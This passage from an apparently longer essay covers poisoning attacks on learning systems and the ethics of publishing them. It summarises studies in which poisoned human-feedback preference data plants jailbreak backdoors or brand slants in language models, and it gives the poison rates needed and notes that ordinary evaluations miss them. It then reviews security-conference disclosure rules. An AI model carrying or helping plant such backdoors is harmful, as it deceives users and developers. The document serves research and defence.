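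The usual signs of healthy training don't help much if somebody has corrupted the reward. Developers check that the reward rises during training, but in this case a rise means the system is getting better at the wrong thing. The system would also do well on tests of speed and smoothness. A tester needs a measure of success that the attacker couldn't have altered, such as a person checking where the bricks ended up.

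Some corrupted objectives are easy to spot; for example, anyone watching the five-position learner walk into a wall would notice. A backdoored behavioural cloner can also be just as hard to detect as a learner with a corrupted objective, until its trigger appears. The difference in how hard the two are to detect is greatest when the corrupted objective agrees with the correct one on everything the tester checks.

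### Poisoned preferences in language models

The best measurements of corrupted objectives come from chatbots, whose developers infer an objective from people's choices between two replies. They train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who adds a cue to some prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the smaller of two reward models ranked the safe reply higher in only 42.5% of test cases with the cue, down from 73.3% without poisoning. On ordinary test cases it did as well as before (74.5%, compared with 73.1%), so a standard evaluation would not have detected the poisoning.

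Getting the backdoor into the language model itself was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations. Rando and Tramèr call the training process surprisingly robust to their attack and think poisoning 5% may be impractical. But an attack aimed at a single harmful topic worked at 3%, and the general attack also worked at 3%, though more weakly, when they ran the last stage of training twice.

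*RLHFPoison*, also from 2023, had a more mundane goal, which was to make a model's replies longer. According to *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker reversed selected preferences so that the reward model favoured longer replies, and the final model became more long-winded.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added preference pairs to two public datasets without using a cue. The pairs rewarded speaking well or badly of a chosen company or group. The table shows how often the reward model scored the attacker's reply higher than the one people had preferred.

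| Dataset and slant | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness dataset, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Helpfulness dataset, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Reddit dataset, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Reddit dataset, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary preferences again hardly changed. After one further round of training, the language model produced the kind of reply the attacker wanted about twice as often in most experiments. Detecting the poisoned pairs didn't work well as a defence, but training the reward model and the language model on separate data made the attack less effective.

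One team found that the later training stage resisted the poison, and the other found that this stage amplified it. Both findings can be right, because the attacks had different goals and the teams used different training methods. The evidence is too narrow to show that training on human feedback is, in general, either robust to poisoning or easy to poison.

Later work has made the 5% figure look less certain. When Souly and colleagues poisoned text datasets in 2025, the number of bad documents mattered more than their share. If the same is true of preference data, 2,100 bad conversations might be enough in a dataset of a million, about 0.2% of the total. But Rando and Tramèr found that two rounds of training at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts. They took this as a sign that the share matters more. The two studies used different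 kinds of training, and the question remains open for preference data.

The 2026 attack on the Tinker training service requires a different threat model. A customer who rents the training and controls the whole reward signal isn't limited to corrupting a percentage of it, so a threshold set for a dishonest annotator offers no protection against them.

### What to report, and why

A percentage is hard to interpret without the threat model. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the learner's internal estimates at every step. This strengthens their impossibility result, because if this attacker fails below 0.0069, a less informed one will too. But it also makes their successful attacks less alarming, because a less informed attacker might not manage them. Researchers should therefore assume a powerful attacker when proving safety and a realistic one when warning of a danger.

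A report should give the number of poisoned examples and the total number of examples for each stage of training. Baumgärtner and colleagues report that they poisoned 1% of the preference pairs in the Reddit dataset, and that the poisoned replies made up 5.1% of the examples in an earlier stage, where the language model learned directly from preferred replies. Giving only the first figure would understate the poisoned share in the earlier stage by a factor of five. For reward poisoning, the report should also give the size of the changes, because limiting their size protects against different attackers than limiting the share of examples changed.

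Their table also shows why a clean baseline is essential. The poisoned reward model for the Reddit data preferred the attacker's positive replies 91.2% of the time, but the clean one already did so 62.1% of the time, perhaps because a language model had written those replies and they were better than the average Reddit comment. Poisoning raised the rate by 29 percentage points there and by 65 on the helpfulness data. Comparing only the final scores would make the two attacks look about equally effective.

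If the attack uses a cue, researchers should also test the cue on an unpoisoned model. Rando and Tramèr did, and the cue made almost no difference to the smaller reward model's accuracy (73.3% with it and 73.1% without). They can therefore attribute the later collapse to the poison, whereas Bühler and Schutera could attribute only some of their arm's failures to the poison.

Reports should count training runs separately from attempts, because ninety attempts by one trained arm are only one test of the poisoned data. They should also give some measure of spread. In Rando and Tramèr's tests, the larger reward model's accuracy with the cue was 29.5% at 3% poisoning and 31.4% at 4%. Noise is a more likely explanation than extra poison helping the defender, so readers should not make much of differences of a point or two.

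Anyone who proposes a defence should test it against an attacker who knows how it works, because Tramèr and colleagues found that defences that pass easier tests often fail this one. Randomly corrupted actions, of the kind Liu and colleagues used, are a fair test of resistance to accidents and careless attackers, but weak evidence of resistance to a patient attacker. A proof has an advantage here because it covers every attacker its assumptions allow, including those who have read it. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, so researchers should state them next to the result and specify which ones the tested system meets.

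Finally, a paper should claim no more than it tested, so that a curator can base a decision on the claim. "Robust to 20% poisoning" is too broad for Liu and colleagues' experiments. It would be accurate to say that their method kept four simulated legged robots close to expert performance when the researchers randomly corrupted the actions in up to 20% of the training pairs, and that they didn't test backdoors.

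### False alarms and false reassurance

Researchers have an incentive to exaggerate the danger when they attack systems and to exaggerate how fully they have solved it when they defend them, and both exaggerations do harm.

Corrupting 0.5% of annotations can break a reward model, but compromising the final model in the same study took about ten times as many, even with no quality checks. Someone who read only the first figure might conclude that a few hundred bad labels would make a commercial chatbot dangerous. A robotics hub that believed a similar headline might stop accepting recordings from anonymous hobbyists, who would then lose access to the shared pool, even though screening might have handled the threat. Alarm can also prompt people to become attackers, as may have happened in the Poison Fountain campaign.

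Exaggerating a defence can be worse than exaggerating an attack because the error is harder to correct. Others will try to reproduce an exaggerated attack and fail, but an exaggerated defence will seem sound until somebody attacks it. A company that reads "5% is needed" might stop checking its annotators, although a narrower attack worked at 3% and a different one had measurable effects with 1% of the preference pairs. An operator who reads "intrinsically robust" might leave a reward channel unprotected against an attacker willing to sustain the attack.

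When the possible harm is severe, a robot maker has reason to keep a generous safety margin, since an unnecessary filter usually does less harm than an injury. Researchers should still report the number without inflating it, because readers who face different stakes need an accurate figure to set their own margins.

### Better inference of aims is also dual use

A version of the same problem arises in research that aims only to help machines understand people better. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied demonstrators who are still learning a task. In a small simulated world with 25 possible reward functions, an inference program that wrongly assumed the demonstrator's behavior was fixed raised the probability of the true reward function barely above its initial 4%. A program that allowed for learning usually did well, even when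 it had some details of the learning process wrong.

This helps with honest mistakes, because people who demonstrate a new task are often still learning it. But Giles and Chan point out in their impact statement that bad actors could also use better inference. Rewards for courteous driving and deliberately rude driving are equally hard to write down, and inferring rewards from examples makes both easier to specify. They add that a better model of someone's preferences could help a scammer target that person.

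Giles and Chan's own experiments probably provide very little uplift, since they used simulated demonstrators in tiny worlds. Their general point is still sound, and it also matters for poisoning. A method that extracts more from each demonstration might also extract more from each bad one, so an attacker would need fewer of them. Giles and Chan didn't test this, but researchers who improve reward inference could, by reporting results on corrupted demonstrations alongside clean ones.

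Their statement is only a few paragraphs long, but it names specific misuses that a reader can assess. The impact statement by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues lists only benefits, although their calculation can produce a working attack.

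## What conferences require and what authors do

Conference organisers influence some of these decisions, because most researchers want to present their work at a conference and organisers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Each conference publishes a call for papers that sets out what a submission must contain. The four leading computer security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (which accepted the hypocrite commits paper), ACM CCS and the NDSS Symposium. The table compares their latest rules, along with the stricter ones that USENIX applied in 2026.

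| Conference | Ethics section | Telling those affected | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Compulsory for every paper | As soon as researchers find a flaw, unless they can justify waiting | Authors must share them or explain why not |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | No separate rule, but a pointer to the 2026 guidelines | Authors must share them or explain why not |
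| IEEE S&P 2027 | A form for every submission and a section in every accepted paper | By the deadline for answering reviewers | Strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Compulsory if the paper raises ethical concerns | Follows the 2026 USENIX policy | Authors must list them and justify withholding any |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | A report or a plan, if the flaw could have a high impact | Strongly encouraged |

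All four conferences can reject a paper over ethics, even where the ethics section is optional. ACM CCS leaves authors to judge whether their paper raises concerns, but under ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers*, anyone in doubt should include the section.

The disclosure rules do not clearly cover poisoning research. The IEEE symposium's deadline applies to vulnerabilities in deployed systems, such as a flaw in a particular program. A team that has shown on its own robot arm that behavioural cloning can learn a backdoor could reasonably argue that it has found no such vulnerability. The symposium also requires authors who develop new tools, including new kinds of attack, to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. This rule covers a poisoning method even if nobody has tried it on a system in use.

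### The USENIX stakeholder analysis

Davis and colleagues suggest that security papers often neglect ethics because their authors don't realise what the work could lead to. The 2026 USENIX rules tried to address this by making authors think about everyone the work might affect. According to USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers*, authors had up to one page in which to do the following:

1. List the people and organisations that the research might affect, including the research team, companies and society at large.
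2. Describe how running the research may have affected each of them, and how publishing it might affect them now and later.
3. State which ethical principles they considered. USENIX suggests starting from the four in the Menlo Report.
4. Describe what they did to reduce the harms, and which harms remain.
5. Explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

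USENIX counts violations of people's rights as harms even when nobody suffers a tangible loss. For example, recording people's behaviour without their consent would count as a harm even if the researchers did nothing damaging with the recordings.

Consider the hypothetical researchers who made a robot arm freeze by altering four of 300 training episodes. Part of their analysis might look like this:

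| Who | Running the experiment | Publishing the result |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | The arm could hit one of them | Other people may blame them for a later attack |
| Volunteers who recorded the original episodes | No effect while the altered copy stays private | Readers could connect their names with sabotage |
| The dataset host | No effect | It has to build a filter, and contributors may trust it less |
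| Owners of similar arms | No effect | An attacker could copy the method, or a filter could protect them |
| Other laboratories | No effect | They can check the result and test defences |

Most of the possible effects are in the last column, and a team that wrote only about its laboratory precautions would leave out nearly all of them.

The analysis can lead researchers to conflicting conclusions about whether to publish. If they expect a filter to prevent more attacks than the paper causes, weighing benefits against harms favours publication. But the owners of the arms never agreed to any additional risk, and someone who puts rights first could object on their behalf. USENIX tells authors who reach conflicting conclusions to explain which one they followed and why. It also warns them against deciding first and then looking for an argument to support the decision, and acknowledges that the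 most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

Authors can't rely on precedent or on a university ethics board to show that their work is ethical. USENIX does not accept a procedure as ethical just because an earlier paper used it, and it points out that ethics boards may not understand security research. The board that reviewed the hypocrite commits study, for example, classified it as not involving human subjects.

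USENIX also asks authors to state whom they told about a vulnerability and what happened next. It suggests going through a body that coordinates disclosure, such as CISA in the United States, if a flaw affects many organisations. This advice is useful for pooled demonstrations, which have many unknown users.

### The open-science rule

The same 2026 conference required authors to share the artifacts that reviewers would need to evaluate the paper. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, the penalty for not sharing them is immediate rejection, even if the reviewers had conditionally accepted the paper. Researchers who study poisoning could therefore conclude from their ethics analysis that they should withhold the altered recordings, and then read that withholding artifacts would get their paper rejected.

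The full rules are more flexible. In its call for artifacts, USENIX accepts ethical concerns as a reason not to share something, such as attack code for unknown software flaws. The main call also lets authors withhold attack methods that people could misuse before anyone has deployed a defence. Authors must explain the omission and should still share everything else. The researchers with the robot arm could therefore withhold the script that alters the recordings and share the rest.

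No patch will mark the end of this exception for a weakness in behavioural cloning, so the rule can be read in two ways. One team might decide that the exception ends when the largest dataset host starts screening uploads, while another might keep its code private indefinitely because some hosts will never screen them.

The 2026 rules were also unclear about whether authors could show sensitive material to reviewers only. USENIX made acceptance conditional on keeping public any artifacts submitted with a paper. Taken literally, this meant that a team couldn't let reviewers inspect its poisoned episodes without later publishing them. The organisers may well have allowed reviewer-only access, since the call elsewhere treated availability during review and availability after publication as separate matters. But a cautious team might have withheld the episodes, leaving reviewers unable to check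 the central claim.

For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit artifacts whenever possible and to identify any that they won't make public. Only the assigned reviewers may see them, and they must keep them confidential. USENIX now lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for not sharing something publicly, and no longer ties that reason to the arrival of a defence. This makes it easier for authors to withhold an attack that has no complete fix, but also code that they simply don't want others to examine, so reviewers will need to question vague claims of risk.

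When authors can't share an artifact in full, ACM CCS encourages them to provide a partial, synthetic or redacted version that still lets reviewers assess the method. For a poisoning study, that might be a set of altered recordings made for an imaginary robot, which would show how the researchers changed the data without giving attackers files ready to upload.

### Using the publication date as an embargo

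A conference's timetable can give defenders a head start. For USENIX Security 2027, the first submission deadline was 25 August 2026, and the final versions of accepted papers are due on 14 January 2027, after which USENIX posts them online. A team that warned a dataset host on the day it submitted would give the host at least 142 days' notice. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold the paper until the conference opens on 11 August 2027, which would extend the notice to 351 days.

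Second-round papers are published when the conference opens, without authors having to request it. A host warned on that round's submission date, 26 January 2027, has 197 days before publication. All of these periods are longer than the Zero Day Initiative's usual 120 days.

A head start disappears if the researchers post their paper online while they wait. USENIX and the IEEE symposium allow preprints during review, and NDSS discourages them but doesn't forbid them. These conferences therefore have limited control over when an attack becomes public. A committee could decide that a paper reveals too much and ask for changes months after the original went online.

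An embargo on the official paper makes sense only if the authors also hold back the preprint. The IEEE symposium requires authors to tell affected parties by the deadline for answering reviewers, but not before posting a preprint. Authors who post first can therefore meet that deadline even if attackers and defenders learn of the vulnerability on the same day.

### How security conferences came to ask about ethics

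The best evidence on these rules comes from a 2026 study by Hantke and colleagues. They analyzed 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences, read review forms and messages from conference chairs, counted mentions of ethics in published papers, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers.

Conference rules on research ethics are fairly recent. USENIX Security added one sentence on the subject to its call for papers in 2013, NDSS followed in 2015, and the other two first mentioned ethics in their 2017 calls. None of the calls mentioned the Menlo Report until 2022, ten years after it came out.

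The IEEE symposium and USENIX set up research ethics committees in 2022. A reviewer who is worried about a paper can flag it, and one or two committee members then examine it and question the authors. The committee can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs decide. Nine interviewees mentioned the hypocrite commits paper when explaining why the conferences had become more concerned about ethics. One senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

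According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025 was the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. The requirement surprised many authors, and the conference rejected over 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because they lacked the section. This figure presumably refers to papers rejected without a full review, since leading conferences turn down most submissions anyway. It therefore reflects how many authors failed to follow a new formatting rule, not how many acted unethically.

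USENIX's 2025 guidelines required authors to think carefully about ethics but didn't require them to follow the suggested approach exactly. The guidelines were stricter about including an ethics section. A paper could be rejected for not putting its ethical reasoning under the right heading, even if the team had considered every relevant risk.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required a separate ethics section in 2026, but let authors write only "None". For 2027 it still accepts that answer, but encourages authors to explain how they reached it. The explanation matters for poisoning research because an answer like "None, because we attacked only our own robot" would show a reviewer that the authors hadn't considered what readers might do with the method.

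### The case for compulsory sections

The most persuasive argument that Hantke and colleagues heard came from an interviewee who thought the worst problems arise in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". An optional ethics section does little about these problems because those authors will leave it out. Reviewers may also miss the problem, particularly if they focus on technical details, and the ethics committee usually sees only the papers that reviewers flag.

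A robotics student who poisons a private copy of a dataset could easily conclude that the project has nothing to do with ethics. If the student had to answer a question about publication, they would have to consider at least once who might use the method.

More than half of the interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference and still used that reflection as a starting point for new papers. Others valued the sections because they gave junior researchers examples or showed reviewers reasoning that authors would otherwise not have shared.

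The interviewees mostly thought the sections took little effort to write, since a paper with no ethical issues needs only a short explanation. They also thought that conferences must be able to reject unethical work, preferably after giving the authors a chance to respond. Researchers can often still warn a software company during review, but they cannot undo the mistreatment of a participant.

### Box-ticking

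The same interviews give good reasons to doubt that a compulsory section makes people think. Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or using language models to write their own sections. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. One programme chair said that almost everyone they had spoken to hated the requirement.

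Six interviewees argued that some work, such as cryptography or analyzing code on one's own computer, doesn't need a detailed discussion. Researchers who run contained poisoning experiments may be tempted to claim the same exemption, even though publication carries its own risks.

Almost any team that attacks a robot could write the standard sentence that its work raises awareness and helps developers build safer systems, but that claim is too general to check. A more useful section would give reviewers something to check by naming the people who could act on the finding, explaining what the authors told them and justifying the release of each artifact.

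Several interviewees suggested replacing free-form sections with a checklist like the one used by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with standard questions and some space for explanation. This would help authors who don't know what to write and prevent rejections over a wrong heading. It could also make it easier to answer without thinking, since writing "not applicable" takes even less effort than copying a paragraph. For poisoning papers, a question such as "Whom have you told, and when?" would be harder to answer carelessly than "Have you considered the ethical implications?"

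Hantke and colleagues' interviews show which arguments researchers find convincing, but not how common each view is. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, and the sample excluded researchers who had never published at these conferences. The study also had a link to the rules it examined, because USENIX lists Ben Stock, one of the study's four authors, as a programme co-chair of the 2026 conference, which kept the compulsory section. The lead author did the interviews without the principal investigator, which should have made it easier for people to criticise the rules.

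### Why the rules keep changing

Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their ethics guidelines from year to year. USENIX has since changed its guidelines again, making the ethics section optional for 2027, although authors who don't discuss ethics adequately may have to provide more information. USENIX expects work that uses established methods to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks.

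That is a reasonable response to complaints about pointless paperwork, but it depends on authors recognising which risks are new. Simulated poisoning attacks are an established research method. If the same attack also works on a popular home robot, the risk may be quite different, even though the experiment looks almost identical when written up. A compulsory section was supposed to reach the researchers who most need to notice that difference.

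The change has also left the conferences with inconsistent policies. ACM CCS 2026 refers its authors to the 2026 USENIX ethics policy, which USENIX now offers only as a source of examples and guidance. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Interviewees generally liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four, but doubted that enough people would have time to serve on it.

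Three of the junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee before starting a project. At least four senior ones thought this would take too much time. Two senior interviewees recalled a service like this that had closed because few people used it. Advice after a live test on somebody else's platform comes too late, but after a contained poisoning experiment a committee can still influence what the authors publish, provided they haven't already posted it.

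In 2027, USENIX Security also stopped accepting papers whose specific purpose is to replicate earlier work, though it had invited them the year before. Syeda and Elmahallawy couldn't reliably reproduce two published robot attacks. A careful study of why would help hosts decide which attacks to guard against, but it would now have to offer more than replication to get into USENIX Security.

### Research outside the security conferences

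A strict ethics rule at a security conference affects only the papers submitted there, and some research on corrupted demonstrations falls outside these conferences' scope. In 2026 USENIX excluded machine-learning papers mainly about robustness to noisy data, and required papers on attacks to describe the attacker and discuss how practical the attack was. NDSS may reject papers without review if their main contribution is to AI or machine learning.

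The boundary makes sense for the conferences but less so for dual use. A paper on learning from clumsy human demonstrators involves no attacker, so a security conference might well turn it away. An attacker could still learn from its results how much bad data a robot tolerates. A method that helps a robot infer its owner's aims could be dual-use in the way Giles and Chan describe, and its authors might never encounter a security reviewer.

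USENIX's requirement to describe the attacker is worth copying elsewhere. It asked authors to state which parts of the system were under attack, how general the attack was and how practical it would be. If a robotics paper included this information, a dataset host would know whether the attacker needed to control the entire training process or could just upload a few episodes.

Rejection also does little to stop an existing paper from circulating, since its authors can submit it to another conference or leave it online as a preprint. A junior and a senior interviewee largely dismissed this concern because papers outside the leading conferences do little for academic careers. That may discourage researchers, but attackers can use a method wherever it was published.

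The leading conferences have sometimes accepted a controversial paper and attached a public statement about its ethics. Some interviewees thought this made the decision more transparent, while others worried that it set a bad precedent. Preprints usually lack the statement, so many readers never see it. The IEEE symposium now publishes reviewers' remaining concerns with every accepted paper, and it could use that document to warn readers that, for example, nobody had notified the affected dataset host. The preprint would also lack this warning unless the authors added it.

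### What authors write

Before USENIX made ethics sections compulsory, most security papers didn't discuss ethics. Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related terms in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences in 2024. USENIX Security had the highest share, at 28.3%, and ACM CCS the lowest, at 16.5%. These figures come from a keyword search, so a passing reference to an ethics board counts as much as a full analysis. The share has risen since the early 2010s, which may be partly because fields such as user studies, where researchers have long discussed ethics, have also grown.

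In a review of 54 papers on offensive AI agents (AI systems that carry out attacks), 31 papers (about 57%) recognised that the work was dual-use, but only eight (about 15%) reported specific countermeasures. Some authors may have taken precautions that they didn't describe, and a paper about a weak attack may not need many. Still, the difference suggests that authors required to mention dual use would often do so without taking countermeasures.

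The following table compares two papers on poisoned demonstrations with two attack papers from nearby fields that do discuss ethics:

| Paper | What the researchers attacked | Ethics statement | What they made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | A simulated driving policy | None | Code and videos |
| Bühler and Schutera | A model controlling their own robot arm | None | Code and data |
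| Huang, Balashankar and colleagues | Language models on a rented training service | Organised around the Menlo principles | Attack code, but not the corrupted model |
| Le Mercier and colleagues | Language models that read a malicious phrase | Argues that publication helps developers | Attack code, with a detector in a companion paper |

Neither paper on poisoned demonstrations mentions telling a dataset host or model developer before publication. Kalra and colleagues attacked a small simulated car, so it isn't obvious whom they should have warned. Bühler and Schutera had clearer candidates, such as the host of the community collection in their 230-episode estimate, who would have had good reason to see the estimate before publication.

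All four teams released code, including the two that discussed ethics, so an ethics statement doesn't necessarily mean that researchers will release less. It does give readers reasoning they can dispute. Anyone who thinks Huang, Balashankar and colleagues' defence is too weak to justify publishing the attack can say so, but Kalra and colleagues' readers have to guess whether the team considered the question.

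Four papers chosen by hand can't show what the field usually does, and the two without statements may have complied fully with the rules that applied to them. As written, both would have needed an ethics section for USENIX Security 2026 but would not strictly need one for the 2027 conference. Researchers may also have emailed a host without saying so in the paper, either because they didn't think it worth mentioning or because the host asked them to keep the exchange private. A sentence in the paper giving the date of the warning and the response would let readers know that a host was told, and would show the next team whom to contact.
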